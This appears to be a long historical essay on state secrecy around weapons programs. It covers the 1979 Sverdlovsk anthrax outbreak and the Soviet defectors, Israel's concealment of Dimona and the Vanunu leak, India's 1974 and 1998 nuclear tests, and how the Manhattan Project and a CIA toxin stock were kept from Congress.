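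News of the outbreak reached the West through emigrants. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified documents, trace the first report to a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt in October 1979. That month the CIA noted that Sverdlovsk had a suspected biological warfare installation, but thought the evidence too weak to blame it for the deaths. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepts from the spring and found evidence of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the defense minister. Nobody had known to look for these signs at the time, as with the radar at Krasnoyarsk.

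By early March 1980 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) had concluded that the evidence pointed "strongly to an illegal store of biological agents". Washington demanded an explanation that month. The Soviet news agency Tass replied on 24 March with an article, "A Germ of Lying", which said the outbreak was natural and accused the Americans of stoking the arms race.

American analysts correctly identified the source of the anthrax but got much of the rest wrong. In a public account in 1986, the DIA said that a pressurized system had probably exploded and released as much as 10 kilograms of dry spores, and it cited reports of 1,000 or more cases. Deaths had continued for nearly two months, longer than the analysts thought inhaled anthrax could explain, so they supposed that some of the later victims had eaten meat from animals infected by the same release.

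The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons, to look at the evidence. He noticed that the reports contained no sign of intestinal anthrax, which the second part of the American theory required, and began to doubt the sources, most of whom were repeating what they had heard from Soviet doctors. An American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk told him he had seen nothing unusual that April. Meselson's own work also helped show that the Reagan administration's other main charge, that Soviet allies were using a toxin known as yellow rain in Southeast Asia, was unsubstantiated. That probably made him trust the agencies even less.

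Soviet officials exploited these doubts with some skill. They invited Meselson to Moscow in August 1986, just before a conference to review the treaty. In April 1988, at his invitation, three health officials who had dealt with the outbreak toured Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Soviet Explanations of 1979 Anthrax Outbreak* (Einsel, 1988), a memorandum from a senior American intelligence officer, records that they admitted 64 deaths among 79 cases, whereas earlier Soviet accounts had admitted a few deaths or none. The new figure was close to the true number. The visitors blamed the deaths on contaminated livestock feed and black-market meat, and showed autopsy data. Veterinarians had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones, which also helped their case. Meselson called the explanation "completely plausible", and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that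 the evidence supported it.

Some of Einsel's objections did not depend on secret sources. Two-thirds of the victims were men, nearly all were adults, and no household had more than one case, which is odd if families were sharing the meat. The whole Soviet Union normally had about 17 intestinal cases a year. The Soviets answered the first point by saying that the head of the household always got the largest portion, an explanation the CIA mocked in a report the following month. But Einsel also relied on intelligence that the government could not publish, and he advised that officials could say little in public beyond what the DIA had said in 1986. American officials therefore could not show independent scientists their best evidence, a disclosure dilemma of the kind Carnegie and Carson describe.

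Investigators settled the matter only when they could visit the city, which Meselson's team did in June 1992 and August 1993. The team saw autopsy slides with the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., Science, 1994) then mapped the victims. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the military facility to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther south along the same line, which matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Forgotten studies from the 1950s also showed that inhaled anthrax can take weeks to produce symptoms, so the late deaths could be explained without bad meat. Meselson had been right to doubt that part of the American theory but had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

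The 1994 article proved that the release had happened, but not that a weapons program existed. Its estimate that at most a gram of spores escaped was compatible with defensive research, which the treaty allows. American specialists insisted that the release must have involved pounds.

Making the map required little more than home addresses, workplaces and a weather record. Local reporters could have collected these within weeks if censorship had not prevented it. This shows more directly than any other part of the story how much the lack of a free press helped the Soviet government.

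After the accident, the government moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, an isolated city in Kazakhstan, and built a plant there that could make an estimated 300 tons of spores in 220 days. American officials did not learn the full extent of the plant until 1995, after Kazakhstan became independent and let them in.

### Two defectors and an admission

Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989, according to *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010). Zilinskas gives March, but the later date fits better with what both sides did next. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Pasechnik described a program ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated.

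The two governments kept this secret. President George H. W. Bush met Gorbachev at Malta that December and did not mention it. Soviet officials realized how much Pasechnik could reveal and meanwhile argued about what to say. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the Americans that Sverdlovsk was under investigation. Dmitri Yazov, the defense minister, objected that exchanging information would contradict every Soviet claim that the country had never had biological weapons, and the ministry backed down.

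On 14 May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow, again in private. The next day Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry, wrote to Gorbachev about the program. Hoffman, who published the letter, considers it very selective and concludes that Soviet officials lied to one another and to their president as well as to the world. On 1 August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, assured the US secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons." In his memoirs, Shevardnadze alluded to the episode as an unpleasant story he did not intend to tell.

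British and American experts visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991, in visits that Davis says were kept secret, and came away more suspicious than before. A Soviet team toured former American sites in return that December. It included Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, who resigned and fled to the United States in 1992. In his memoir *Biohazard*, written under the name Ken Alibek, he claims that his debriefings gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the program. He may be slightly overstating his role, since Pasechnik had already been talking to the British for more than two years.

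Boris Yeltsin, who led Russia after the Soviet Union dissolved, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk at the time of the accident. In February 1992 he told Bush privately that the American accusations were correct, and that spring he said so in the Russian press. When an interviewer asked why he had kept quiet, he said that "nobody asked me about it". He also said that he had gone to the head of the KGB about the weapons work, and that the KGB had later admitted that the military caused the outbreak. Yeltsin thought the work had stopped, so he may not have known the full extent of the program. Still, a leading politician had known that the official story was false and had not corrected it in public.

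Even this exposure was incomplete. The insiders who have talked described only the nominally civilian side, as Zilinskas pointed out in an earlier article. He considers the Defense Ministry's side larger and more important, although it was the smaller of the two by Davis's staff figures. According to his 2016 paper, none of the officers who ran the program has discussed it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. The ministry's institutes remain closed. Russia has again denied that the offensive program existed, and disclosing information about it is now a crime there.

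### How much of the delay was due to Soviet secrecy

Suspicion, proof and public exposure came years apart. The table counts from March 1975, when the treaty took effect.

| Event | Date | Years after the treaty took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suspicion: the DIA concludes that Sverdlovsk probably held an illegal store | March 1980 | 5 |
| Proof: Pasechnik describes Biopreparat to the British | Late 1989 | About 14½ |
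| Public exposure: Yeltsin confirms the program in the press | Spring 1992 | 17 |

Each date is debatable. The CIA was already watching the Sverdlovsk site in October 1979, and readers of West German or British newspapers could have learned of the accusation in early 1980. But ordinary readers had no good way to tell this true accusation from the false one about yellow rain.

Few people in the West were looking for the program in its first five years. Davis writes that after the American renunciation of 1969 and the treaty, Western governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let specialists retire or move to other work. In 1979 a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis blames a preoccupation with nuclear weapons, and says that technical experts did not persuade their own governments that the program was real until 1989 to 1991. He was one of those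 experts, working in British defense intelligence, so he may exaggerate how clear the warnings were. Leitenberg and Zilinskas judge that American intelligence on the subject was meager and often dubious in the 1970s and only a little better in the 1980s, though they caution that an unknown number of reports are still secret.

After 1980 the Americans had a fairly good case and presented it badly. A newspaper column from November 1980, which the CIA kept in its files, criticized the Carter administration for its reluctance to hold Moscow to account for breaking its treaty promises. The Reagan administration was willing to do so, but it tied Sverdlovsk to yellow rain and lost credibility when the yellow rain charge failed. In 1986 the DIA stated publicly that the Soviet effort was much too large for any defensive purpose, which was true and, if anything, an understatement. Governments became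 certain only after a defector came forward, so Soviet secrecy probably accounts for most of the delay in these years. Still, a more careful American case might have persuaded scientists like Meselson sooner.

In the last two and a half years, the program stayed hidden from the public mainly because two open states, Britain and the United States, chose not to expose it. They had Pasechnik's account from late 1989 but raised it only in private, while they were negotiating over the future of Germany and Gorbachev was losing his grip on power.

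## Israel and India: democracies that kept nuclear programs secret

Israel and India both built nuclear weapons in secret while they had competitive elections, an opposition in parliament, and newspapers that often attacked the government. Their record counts against the claim that open states are bad at hiding such programs. Israel concealed its reactor from the United States for years and has never officially admitted having the bomb. India surprised American intelligence agencies with nuclear tests in 1974 and 1998, although the agencies had studied its nuclear work since the 1950s.

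### Hiding Dimona

In 1955 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's prime minister and defense minister, asked Shimon Peres, who ran the defense ministry for him, to find out how Israel could acquire the means to make nuclear explosives. Peres thought Israel should buy the technology abroad. In October 1957 he signed a secret agreement with France for a plutonium-producing reactor near Dimona, in the Negev desert. Norway agreed in February 1959 to sell Israel 20 tons of heavy water for the reactor, and Britain shipped it from its surplus. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) argues from declassified American documents that Israel was hiding the project mainly from the United States, which could have pressed France to cancel the deal or insist on inspections.

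Peres let few people know about the program. He bypassed Israel's Atomic Energy Commission, apparently in part because its chairman, Ernst David Bergmann, talked too freely. Israel also bought a small research reactor for a site at Soreq from an American company and started it up in a public ceremony in June 1960. Israeli officials then had an innocent explanation for any talk about reactors.

Clues reached Washington anyway. In early 1958 the Jerusalem Post quoted a French minister as saying that France was supplying Israel with uranium. The State Department asked its embassy to look into it, and Bergmann told an American diplomat that the minister was wrong. He also mentioned an experimental reactor that Israel hoped to build within about two years, which American analysts took to be the one at Soreq. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American official about the heavy water, but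 the memorandum about it never reached senior officials at the State Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. Dino Brugioni, who analyzed photographs for the CIA, later said U-2 spy planes had photographed the excavation in 1958 and that President Eisenhower had seen the pictures and not reacted. In January 1961 a committee of American intelligence specialists concluded that the agencies had enough information to understand what Israel was doing at least a year before they did.

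Israel's nuclear secret leaked in a newspaper more than two years before the American government worked it out. This is a problem for the argument's assumption that rivals read and understand the information that comes out of an open state.

Loose talk finally alerted the Americans. In late July 1960 the director of an Israeli oil company told an employee of the firm that had installed the Soreq reactor that French workers were building a much larger one near Beersheba. The employee told the American embassy. That autumn Henry Gomberg, a professor of nuclear engineering at the University of Michigan, visited Israel as a guest of its Atomic Energy Commission. He found that his hosts had careful instructions about what to discuss. But someone at the Weizmann Institute mentioned, to the distress of Gomberg's guide, that one unit expected to work with gram quantities of plutonium. Gomberg only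 hinted at what he had learned when he met an American official in Paris on his way home, but he gave a full account in Washington on 1 December.

Israeli officials gave visitors different explanations for the reactor site. When the American ambassador, Ogden Reid, asked about the large construction site during a helicopter tour in September 1960, Addy Cohen of the finance ministry said it was a textile plant. That December Cohen told American diplomats that "that was our story at the time", but at 87 he recalled making it up on the spot. Other officials described the site as a weather station, a center for metals research or part of a new university. One senior official told an American that it was a military installation and suggested he ask his military attaché about it. The attachés photographed the site, and the reactor dome was plainly visible.

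### December 1960

On 8 December 1960 the American intelligence agencies formally concluded that Israel was building a reactor complex in the Negev and that producing plutonium for weapons was at least one of its main purposes. The next day Secretary of State Christian Herter showed photographs of the reactor to the Israeli ambassador, who said he knew nothing about it.

The story was in the newspapers within about a week, first in London and then in the New York Times and the Washington Post. John McCone, chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, had leaked some of it, and on 18 December he acknowledged on television that Israel had not told Washington about the reactor. On 21 December Ben-Gurion told the Knesset, Israel's parliament, that the reactor was entirely for peaceful purposes and would train Israelis to use nuclear power for economic development. Three days later he asked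 Reid, with some irritation, "Why in [the] States is everything being told everybody?"

Ben-Gurion had a point, since a free press had exposed Dimona, but it was mostly the American and British press, helped by an American official. An open state's secrets may be more likely to leak from friendly countries than from home, so the exposure of Dimona is weak evidence of how leaky Israel itself was.

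Israel had by then kept the plan secret for five years and the construction site for more than two. Cohen and Burr think that American pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project if Washington had discovered it a year or two earlier. They can't prove this, but it is plausible because both suppliers were anxious to keep their part quiet. The exposure also left open the most important question, whether Israel had a reprocessing plant, because the Israeli government had replaced one cover story with another. A reactor produces plutonium mixed into its spent fuel, and a state that wants a bomb needs a reprocessing plant to separate it. Ben-Gurion said nothing about such a plant. At a White House meeting on 19 December, Eisenhower's science adviser doubted that there was one, while McCone was sure there was.

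### American visits and Israeli silence

Cohen and Burr report in *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* that President Kennedy insisted on periodic inspections of Dimona. American scientists visited about once a year from 1961 to 1969, on dates the Israelis had agreed to. Their hosts chose what to show them and did not show them a reprocessing plant.

The visits may have done more harm than good to American understanding. In December 1960, the US government's atomic intelligence committee had stated without qualification that Dimona would have a reprocessing plant and was for weapons, according to Burr and Cohen's *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (2024). Burr and Cohen know of no later American report that repeated this until the late 1960s; the others all treated the question as unsettled. In its known reports, then, Washington became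 less certain while its own scientists were touring the site. Israel secretly assembled its first nuclear devices on the eve of the June 1967 war, according to an essay republished by the history website Bunk. The visits stopped in 1969. That year, President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a secret understanding that let Israel keep its nuclear weapons as long as it did not declare them, according to Ynet's *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb*.

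Israelis heard even less from their own institutions. Newspapers in Israel must submit articles on security matters to a military censor, whose powers date from emergency regulations the British issued in 1945. Editors of the main newspapers accepted this in an agreement with the army, and in return they received confidential briefings and settled most disputes out of court. Israeli reporters usually get past the censor on nuclear weapons by attributing everything to "foreign reports". Israelis can therefore read that their country has the bomb, but their own press cannot add to what foreigners have already published, so a foreign intelligence officer learns very little from it.

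The Knesset did not hold an open debate on nuclear weapons until February 2000. Issam Makhoul, an Arab member of a small left-wing party, got the debate onto the agenda after petitioning the Supreme Court, and it lasted less than an hour. Peres wrote in his memoirs that private donors abroad had paid for about half of the reactor, which left the legislature less spending to approve. In 1960, American officials suspected that Israel had also diverted American aid and tax-deductible charitable gifts to the project, but they knew so little about its finances that their cost estimates ranged from about $40 million to $200 million.

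### Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Dimona for about nine years and lost his job in 1985. Before he left, he smuggled in a camera and took about sixty photographs. Many showed the reprocessing plant that the American visitors had not found, on six underground levels below an ordinary-looking building. He took the film with him to Australia, where a freelance journalist put him in touch with the Sunday Times of London.

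The Sunday Times spent weeks checking Vanunu's account. It consulted Theodore Taylor, who had designed American nuclear weapons, and Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston and later directed SIPRI. Barnaby questioned Vanunu for two days. The experts considered whether the process he described would work and whether it matched the equipment in his pictures, and they concluded that he was telling the truth. A week before the Sunday Times published its story, the rival Sunday Mirror ran one that treated his account as a possible hoax.

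On 5 October 1986 the Sunday Times reported that Israel was producing about 40 kilograms of plutonium a year and had enough for between 100 and 200 weapons. Israeli agents had already captured Vanunu. One of them, posing as an American tourist, had persuaded him to fly with her from London to Rome on 30 September, and others drugged him there and took him to Israel by sea. A court convicted him of treason and espionage in a closed trial and in 1988 sentenced him to 18 years in prison. He served the full sentence, including more than 11 years in solitary confinement.

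Governments already believed that Israel had the bomb. The New York Times reported in July 1970 that Washington assumed so, American intelligence agencies concluded the same in a secret estimate in 1974, and in 1976 a senior CIA official told a private audience that Israel had 10 to 20 weapons. Vanunu's photographs gave the public its first physical evidence, including of the reprocessing plant, and suggested an arsenal several times larger than most outsiders had supposed. Though honest, Vanunu could not count the weapons, and the upper estimate was probably too high, since SIPRI now credits Israel with about 90 warheads after decades more of production.

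Vanunu's freedom to leave Israel probably mattered more to his leak than freedom of the press. The censor would have stopped him from publishing his story in Israel, and he could expect no legal protection as a whistleblower. But unlike a Soviet weapons scientist, he had a passport and could take his story abroad.

Whistleblower and defector rates weakly support the usual view that democracies find it harder to keep weapons programs secret. The Sunday Times put the staff of Dimona at 2,700. If that figure held from 1960 to 1986, Dimona had one whistleblower in about 70,000 worker-years. The Soviet biological program had perhaps 65,000 people at its height and one known defector in its first sixteen years, or one in about a million worker-years. That makes the Israeli rate about fifteen times higher. But both staff figures are rough, and with only one case on each side, chance could easily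 produce a gap of that size.

### India's test of 1974

Because India had a large and popular civilian nuclear program, it could run reactors openly and needed to hide only the weapons work of a few people inside the program. The law made this easier, since Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru's atomic energy legislation of 1948 imposed secrecy on nuclear research and put uranium under state control (Richelson, 2006, *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*). When a legislator asked why peaceful research needed so much secrecy, Nehru replied that he did not know how to separate it from military research.

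George Perkovich, who wrote the history *India's Nuclear Bomb*, estimates that support for building a nuclear device hardened by late 1971, that scientists began serious work on the components in spring 1972, and that Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved the final preparations that September. By most accounts, no more than about 75 scientists and engineers worked on the device. Gandhi consulted a handful of advisers, and her defense and foreign ministers had at most a couple of days' notice of the test.

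American intelligence did have warnings. *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (National Security Archive, 2011) includes secret reports from late 1971 and early 1972 that India was about to test a nuclear device. One apparently came from a source with a connection to the prime minister's office. In June 1972 a Japanese diplomat told the State Department that India had decided to test and would do it in the Thar Desert, which was almost exactly right. American officials discounted his opinion because it was not his ministry's official view. In 1973 the American Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India became suspicious when an Indian laboratory kept refusing him access for an experiment that the Indian authorities had already approved.

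Nobody put these pieces together. In January 1972, State Department analysts warned that India could probably conceal its preparations because the United States was making only a modest effort to look for them. An estimate that August rated the chances that India had decided to test as roughly even, which a later review called a "waffling" judgment. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger cared much more about Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. American reporting on the subject fell off in the 20 months before the test of 18 May 1974, which, if Perkovich's dates are right, were the months after Gandhi gave her approval. The earlier reports of an imminent test may have contributed to this decline, since analysts who have passed on several false alarms tend to be more careful about the next one.

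Canada, which had supplied the reactor that made the plutonium, was no better informed. The head of its atomic energy organization believed there was no chance of a test while Gandhi and the head of the Indian program, Homi Sethna, remained in office. Other Canadian officials had noticed that India had stopped publishing its plutonium production figures, which was a clue because the country normally published such information. Canada's prime minister warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any explosive.

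### The satellites of 1995 and the surprise of 1998

In late 1995 American satellites photographed activity at Pokhran, the site of India's 1974 nuclear test. Burr (2013) published internal e-mails in which analysts tried to work out why some cables had changed shape between pictures. One analyst called the images "as clear as mud". Despite this uncertainty, in December the American ambassador showed a satellite photograph to the principal secretary of Prime Minister Narasimha Rao and warned him that a test would backfire. On 15 December the New York Times published the story, after its reporter followed up a lead from a private expert on nuclear weapons. Rao had authorized the preparations but not the test, and he did not go ahead with it.

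The ambassador's photograph showed Indian officials what American satellites could see. They planned around it when preparing the 1998 tests, which probably made those tests harder for the United States to detect. The Americans had faced a disclosure dilemma, and they chose to stop one test at the risk of missing another.

India's nuclear intentions were public in 1998. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, promised in its election manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons", and it took office in late March at the head of a coalition. Its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, had asked the American ambassador two years earlier what would happen if India started underground tests. Yet when American officials raised the subject that spring, Indian officials assured them that a long review of security policy was under way and that the government would do nothing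 hasty. *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998) reports that a small circle of senior officials and ministers apparently kept the planning to themselves, so some of the officials who gave these assurances may have believed them. By Indian accounts, the engineers worked mostly at night and put their equipment back before morning.

India announced three tests on 11 May and two more on 13 May. The chairman of the US Senate Intelligence Committee called the lack of warning "a colossal failure". Foreign seismic stations did not register the 13 May tests, so even physical traces are not always reliable evidence.

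David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, reviewed the failure for the director of central intelligence in about ten days. He found that analysts and policymakers had assumed Indian politicians would behave like American ones, who make promises in a campaign and drop them in office. The agencies collected far more satellite images than their staff could read. They also coordinated their sources of information poorly, so a clue from one did not lead anyone to check again with another. One analyst had the regular job of watching for a test. Jeremiah told a reporter that American failure and Indian success were about equally responsible.

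India's 1998 nuclear tests are an odd fit for theories that link openness to honest signals. Lipson and Schultz argue that a democracy reveals its intentions, and India did so in a printed manifesto, but the Americans did not believe it. The tests are also weaker evidence about secrecy than they seem, because every interested government already knew that India could build a bomb, and the new government had to hide its preparations for only about seven weeks. This was much easier than hiding Dimona.

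### What secrecy cost India

India kept its nuclear program secret partly by withholding information from Indians, and this slowed the program. In *New Delhi's Long Nuclear Journey*, Kampani argues that India could not reliably deliver a nuclear weapon until 1994 or 1995, years after foreigners had begun to treat it as a nuclear power, and that its leaders did not make the weapons ready for military use until 1999. He blames these delays on secrecy that came from fear of foreign pressure. In the early 1990s, Indian leaders worried most about American economic sanctions, especially the loss of support from the International Monetary Fund.

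Secrecy hurt India's program by keeping apart people who needed to plan together. The prime minister authorized work on usable weapons only in the spring of 1989. During a crisis with Pakistan over Kashmir the following winter, India thought Pakistan's foreign minister had made a veiled nuclear threat. India had no ready arsenal, and the scientists had not shown the air force their prototype, according to Kampani's book *India's Nuclear Proliferation Policy*. The plan was to drop the bomb from the Mirage 2000, a French fighter, but nobody had asked the air force to find out whether the Mirage could carry it or to learn how to change the aircraft's computer code. The air force had needed about five years to rewrite the code of the Jaguar, an older and simpler aircraft. The government also kept its civilian space engineers away from its missile engineers.

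Officials avoided written records. Kampani (2014), in *Author's Response to H-Diplo*, describes some who wrote their plans in pencil to hide them from their own staff and destroyed the pages after the meeting. This protected the secret very well but left the state with almost no record of its decisions.

Jayita Sarkar, a historian who reviewed the argument, objected that readers cannot check anonymous interviews and that a shortage of money and foreign restrictions on technology may also have slowed India down. Kampani replied that the Indian state had always funded its nuclear scientists generously, and that the aircraft were available because France had sold India two squadrons of Mirages in the 1980s. He seems to have the stronger argument on the Mirages, but his sources are harder to assess. They include senior air force officers, who had good reason to blame the delay on the people who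 had shut them out. His date for reliable delivery is also a little uncertain, since South Asian Voices' *Article Review* gives it as possibly 1996.

Secrecy can make weapons programs less effective in closed states too, as the faked results in the Soviet biological program suggest. But an open state that wants to keep a weapons program secret may have to run a smaller and less efficient one.

### Why the secrets held

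Both countries had fought wars with their neighbors and expected more. In an article on nuclear weapons and democracy, van Buuren argues that more serious outside threats put a democracy under stronger pressure to give up some of its usual controls, but does not claim that every democracy gives in. Most politicians and editors in Israel and India seem to have thought the threats justified giving up some of those controls.

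India's opposition parties had little to gain from exposing the nuclear program. In Germany in 1926, by contrast, the Social Democrats used secret rearmament to bring down a cabinet. Best notes that every major Indian party wanted to keep the nuclear option open, and American analysts predicted in 1972 that a test would be extremely popular, so an opposition leader who revealed the preparations would have been attacking something voters liked. A legislature's power to question the government is unlikely to expose a program if no member wants to know about it. India had an official secrets law from British times but no military censor comparable to Israel's. Its press, however, had little reason to investigate.

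The small number of insiders mattered more for India than for Israel. India needed only seventy-five people to keep its secret for two years, which did not require much luck. Dimona employed thousands, yet Israel hid the most sensitive part of the work there from the public for a quarter of a century. It relied on censorship, severe punishment and, after 1969, the cooperation of a friendly foreign government that did not want to embarrass it.

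Israel and India are only partly comparable to the German and Soviet cases because neither ever joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Dimona was under construction a decade before the treaty existed. Because neither country was bound by the treaty, insiders could not accuse their government of violating it, legislators could not demand to know whether the government was complying, and foreign governments had no general right to inspect.

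The difference is smaller than it appears, because both states had made promises to their suppliers. Israel had promised Norway that it would use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes and had given Norway the right to inspect. India had made similar promises to Canada and the United States, and the State Department told it in 1970 that even a "peaceful" explosion would violate them. India tested anyway and called the test peaceful. These promises gave insiders something to expose, but few citizens cared about the terms of a heavy water contract. A treaty that the public knows about and supports would probably give an insider a stronger motive and a better defense, though it would guarantee neither. A German court held that citizens owed their loyalty to the state and not to the Treaty of Versailles, and the Soviet program broke a treaty for years before its first known defection. Vanunu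 took his photographs to a newspaper even though he had no treaty to cite.

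## The United States and Sweden: programs kept from their legislatures

Few members of the Israeli and Indian parliaments wanted to learn about their countries' nuclear weapons. The US Congress is a better test of whether a legislature can uncover a secret program, because it decides military spending in detail, can make officials testify under oath, and has some members who have built careers on finding waste in the armed forces. Sweden's parliament went further and limited what its nuclear researchers could do. The American and Swedish governments still hid the four projects described here from most of their legislators. The projects range from a program with more than 100,000 workers to less than half an ounce of poison in a storeroom.

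### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), McCubbins and Schwartz described two ways a legislature can watch the executive. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators check some of what agencies do for problems, without waiting for a complaint. In "fire alarm" oversight, they make rules that help citizens, companies and interest groups notice problems and complain, and they step in when somebody does. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly prefers fire alarms, because patrols take a lot of time, much of it spent on things nobody objects to, while members can take credit for answering complaints. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) cites Morris Fiorina's similar point that voters give members little reward for oversight.

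Selin (2023), in *Keeping tabs on the executive*, argues from exploratory data that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had thought. That may well be true of oversight in general, but most members are never cleared to hear about secret weapons programs.

An alarm depends on somebody who knows that something is wrong and is free to say so. Under the theory, as Hall and Miler (2008) describe it, people with a grievance will always raise an alarm. In farm policy they usually will, because farmers know when a payment stops. A secret weapons program mostly affects people who do not know it exists, and those who do know have promised not to talk. The alarm then works only if an insider breaks that promise or outsiders notice side effects, such as the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk.

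Police-patrol oversight, in which legislators inspect agencies themselves, does not depend on leaks, but it does require the executive to let legislators in. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a long disagreement about how much this matters. Some scholars assume that officials will use their expertise to mislead legislators, so that delegating power amounts to giving it up. Others assume that oversight is enough to prevent this. Secret weapons programs should offer the strongest support for the first view.

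### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 129,000 people at its peak in mid-1944, by a commonly published count. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the government's total investment at more than $2 billion. At first, officials paid for the project with money that Congress had approved for other purposes, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. By 1944 they feared that Germany was ahead and wanted more money than they could divert.

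In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson explains how officials got money for the atomic bomb from Congress. The war secretary, Henry Stimson, met the leaders of the House with Vannevar Bush, who organized the government's wartime science, and General George Marshall, whose reputation made a strong impression. Officials met the Senate leaders separately. One senator got a telephone call an hour beforehand and was told not to say where he was going, even to his staff. The leaders agreed to put $800 million into that year's military spending bill under the heading "expediting production" and to discourage questions. Only seven or eight members of Congress knew what the money was for. Edmondson read the floor debates and found nobody who had asked about it.

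Many more members knew that the army was hiding something. In a February 1945 memorandum to Stimson, Patterson (1945), the under secretary of war, wrote that officials had mentioned the project in general terms to House appropriators in secret sessions. Other members had heard about it from constituents. The project employed 120,000 people and had trouble recruiting them, and there were rumors of waste and expensive housing. Patterson described growing impatience among members, who could see that the project was large and costly but could not find out what it was. Two weeks earlier, he had asked a House subcommittee for permission to transfer more money to it. He told the members that the army had spent $1.2 billion so far, but he declined to answer several other questions, and nobody objected.

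The most persistent member of Congress was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for military spending, who toured military sites at his own expense to look for waste. When the army would not let him visit Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it was enriching uranium, he realized that something unusual was going on there. Patterson talked him out of a trip in early 1944, but a year later Engel wrote to Stimson about the project. Patterson thought it indiscreet to have dictated such a letter to a stenographer. When the two men met, Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson told him and two colleagues that he did not know what the project was either. He then advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for a while.

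Engel finally got to Oak Ridge in 1945. Leslie Groves, the general in charge, later wrote that the visiting congressmen were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson could not find Engel's own account, and she advises caution with Groves's stories.

As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee on waste in war spending that once decided to inspect the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington. The War Department refused, and Truman accepted this. Even after he became vice president, officials did not brief him on the bomb until Roosevelt had died, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project* (2018).

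Through police-patrol oversight, Engel and the Truman Committee noticed a very large project that nobody would explain. They could not learn its purpose because the War Department decided who could enter the sites and what to say in closed hearings.

Reporters might have exposed the project, but the government had asked them not to. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship, which relied on voluntary cooperation from the domestic press, sent editors and broadcasters a confidential request to publish nothing about military work on atomic energy or about a list of materials that included uranium. The request was risky because every editor who read it would learn that atomic energy mattered to the war, but most complied. In March 1944 the Cleveland Press published an article about a secret city in New Mexico run by a scientist named Oppenheimer, but its author could only guess at the work done there.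 Sam Rayburn, the speaker of the House, later said he had caught one of the informed congressmen talking to a reporter. He told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter didn't. The project's security officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk or leaked information.

None of this stopped Soviet intelligence, which had been collecting reports on British and American nuclear research since 1941. At least three people at the Los Alamos laboratory passed information about the plutonium bomb to the Soviets: the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, the young American physicist Theodore Hall, and the machinist David Greenglass. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took this secrecy as a sign that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to say so.

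The main rival therefore had something close to proof while the American public and nearly all of Congress knew nothing. The public learned of the project on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima. Almost four years had passed since Roosevelt told Bush to go ahead, and by then exposure could not harm the program.

The war made secrecy much easier. People in Congress told Edmondson that nothing like this could happen now, because members would rush to tell the press. She is less sure, since senior members of the security committees tend to keep what they hear to themselves.

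### The CIA's shellfish toxin

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons. On 14 February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, which are poisons produced by living things. The CIA nevertheless kept about 11 grams of a lethal shellfish toxin in a vault in Washington for another five years. Most of what is publicly known about this comes from hearings that Frank Church's Senate committee held in September 1975 and printed in *Intelligence Activities* (1976).

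The toxin came from a stock that the army's biological laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, maintained for the CIA under a 1952 agreement. Only two or three CIA officers at a time had clearance for this work, and they wrote little down. The stock cost about $75,000 a year to maintain, too little to attract the attention of the congressional appropriations committees.

After Nixon's first order, the Defense Department told the six Fort Detrick laboratories to list all their biological agents. Robert Andrews, an adviser to the department's lawyers, told the Church Committee that the department later extended the order to toxins. The list that the laboratory's special operations division submitted in January 1970 left out the CIA's stock. A draft memorandum to the CIA's director, Richard Helms, dated two days after Nixon's order on toxins, noted the omission and offered to move the stock to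 a private research center in Baltimore. The deputy who was supposed to send the memorandum never signed it, and Helms said he had not seen it. The toxin was moved to the CIA's own vault that month.

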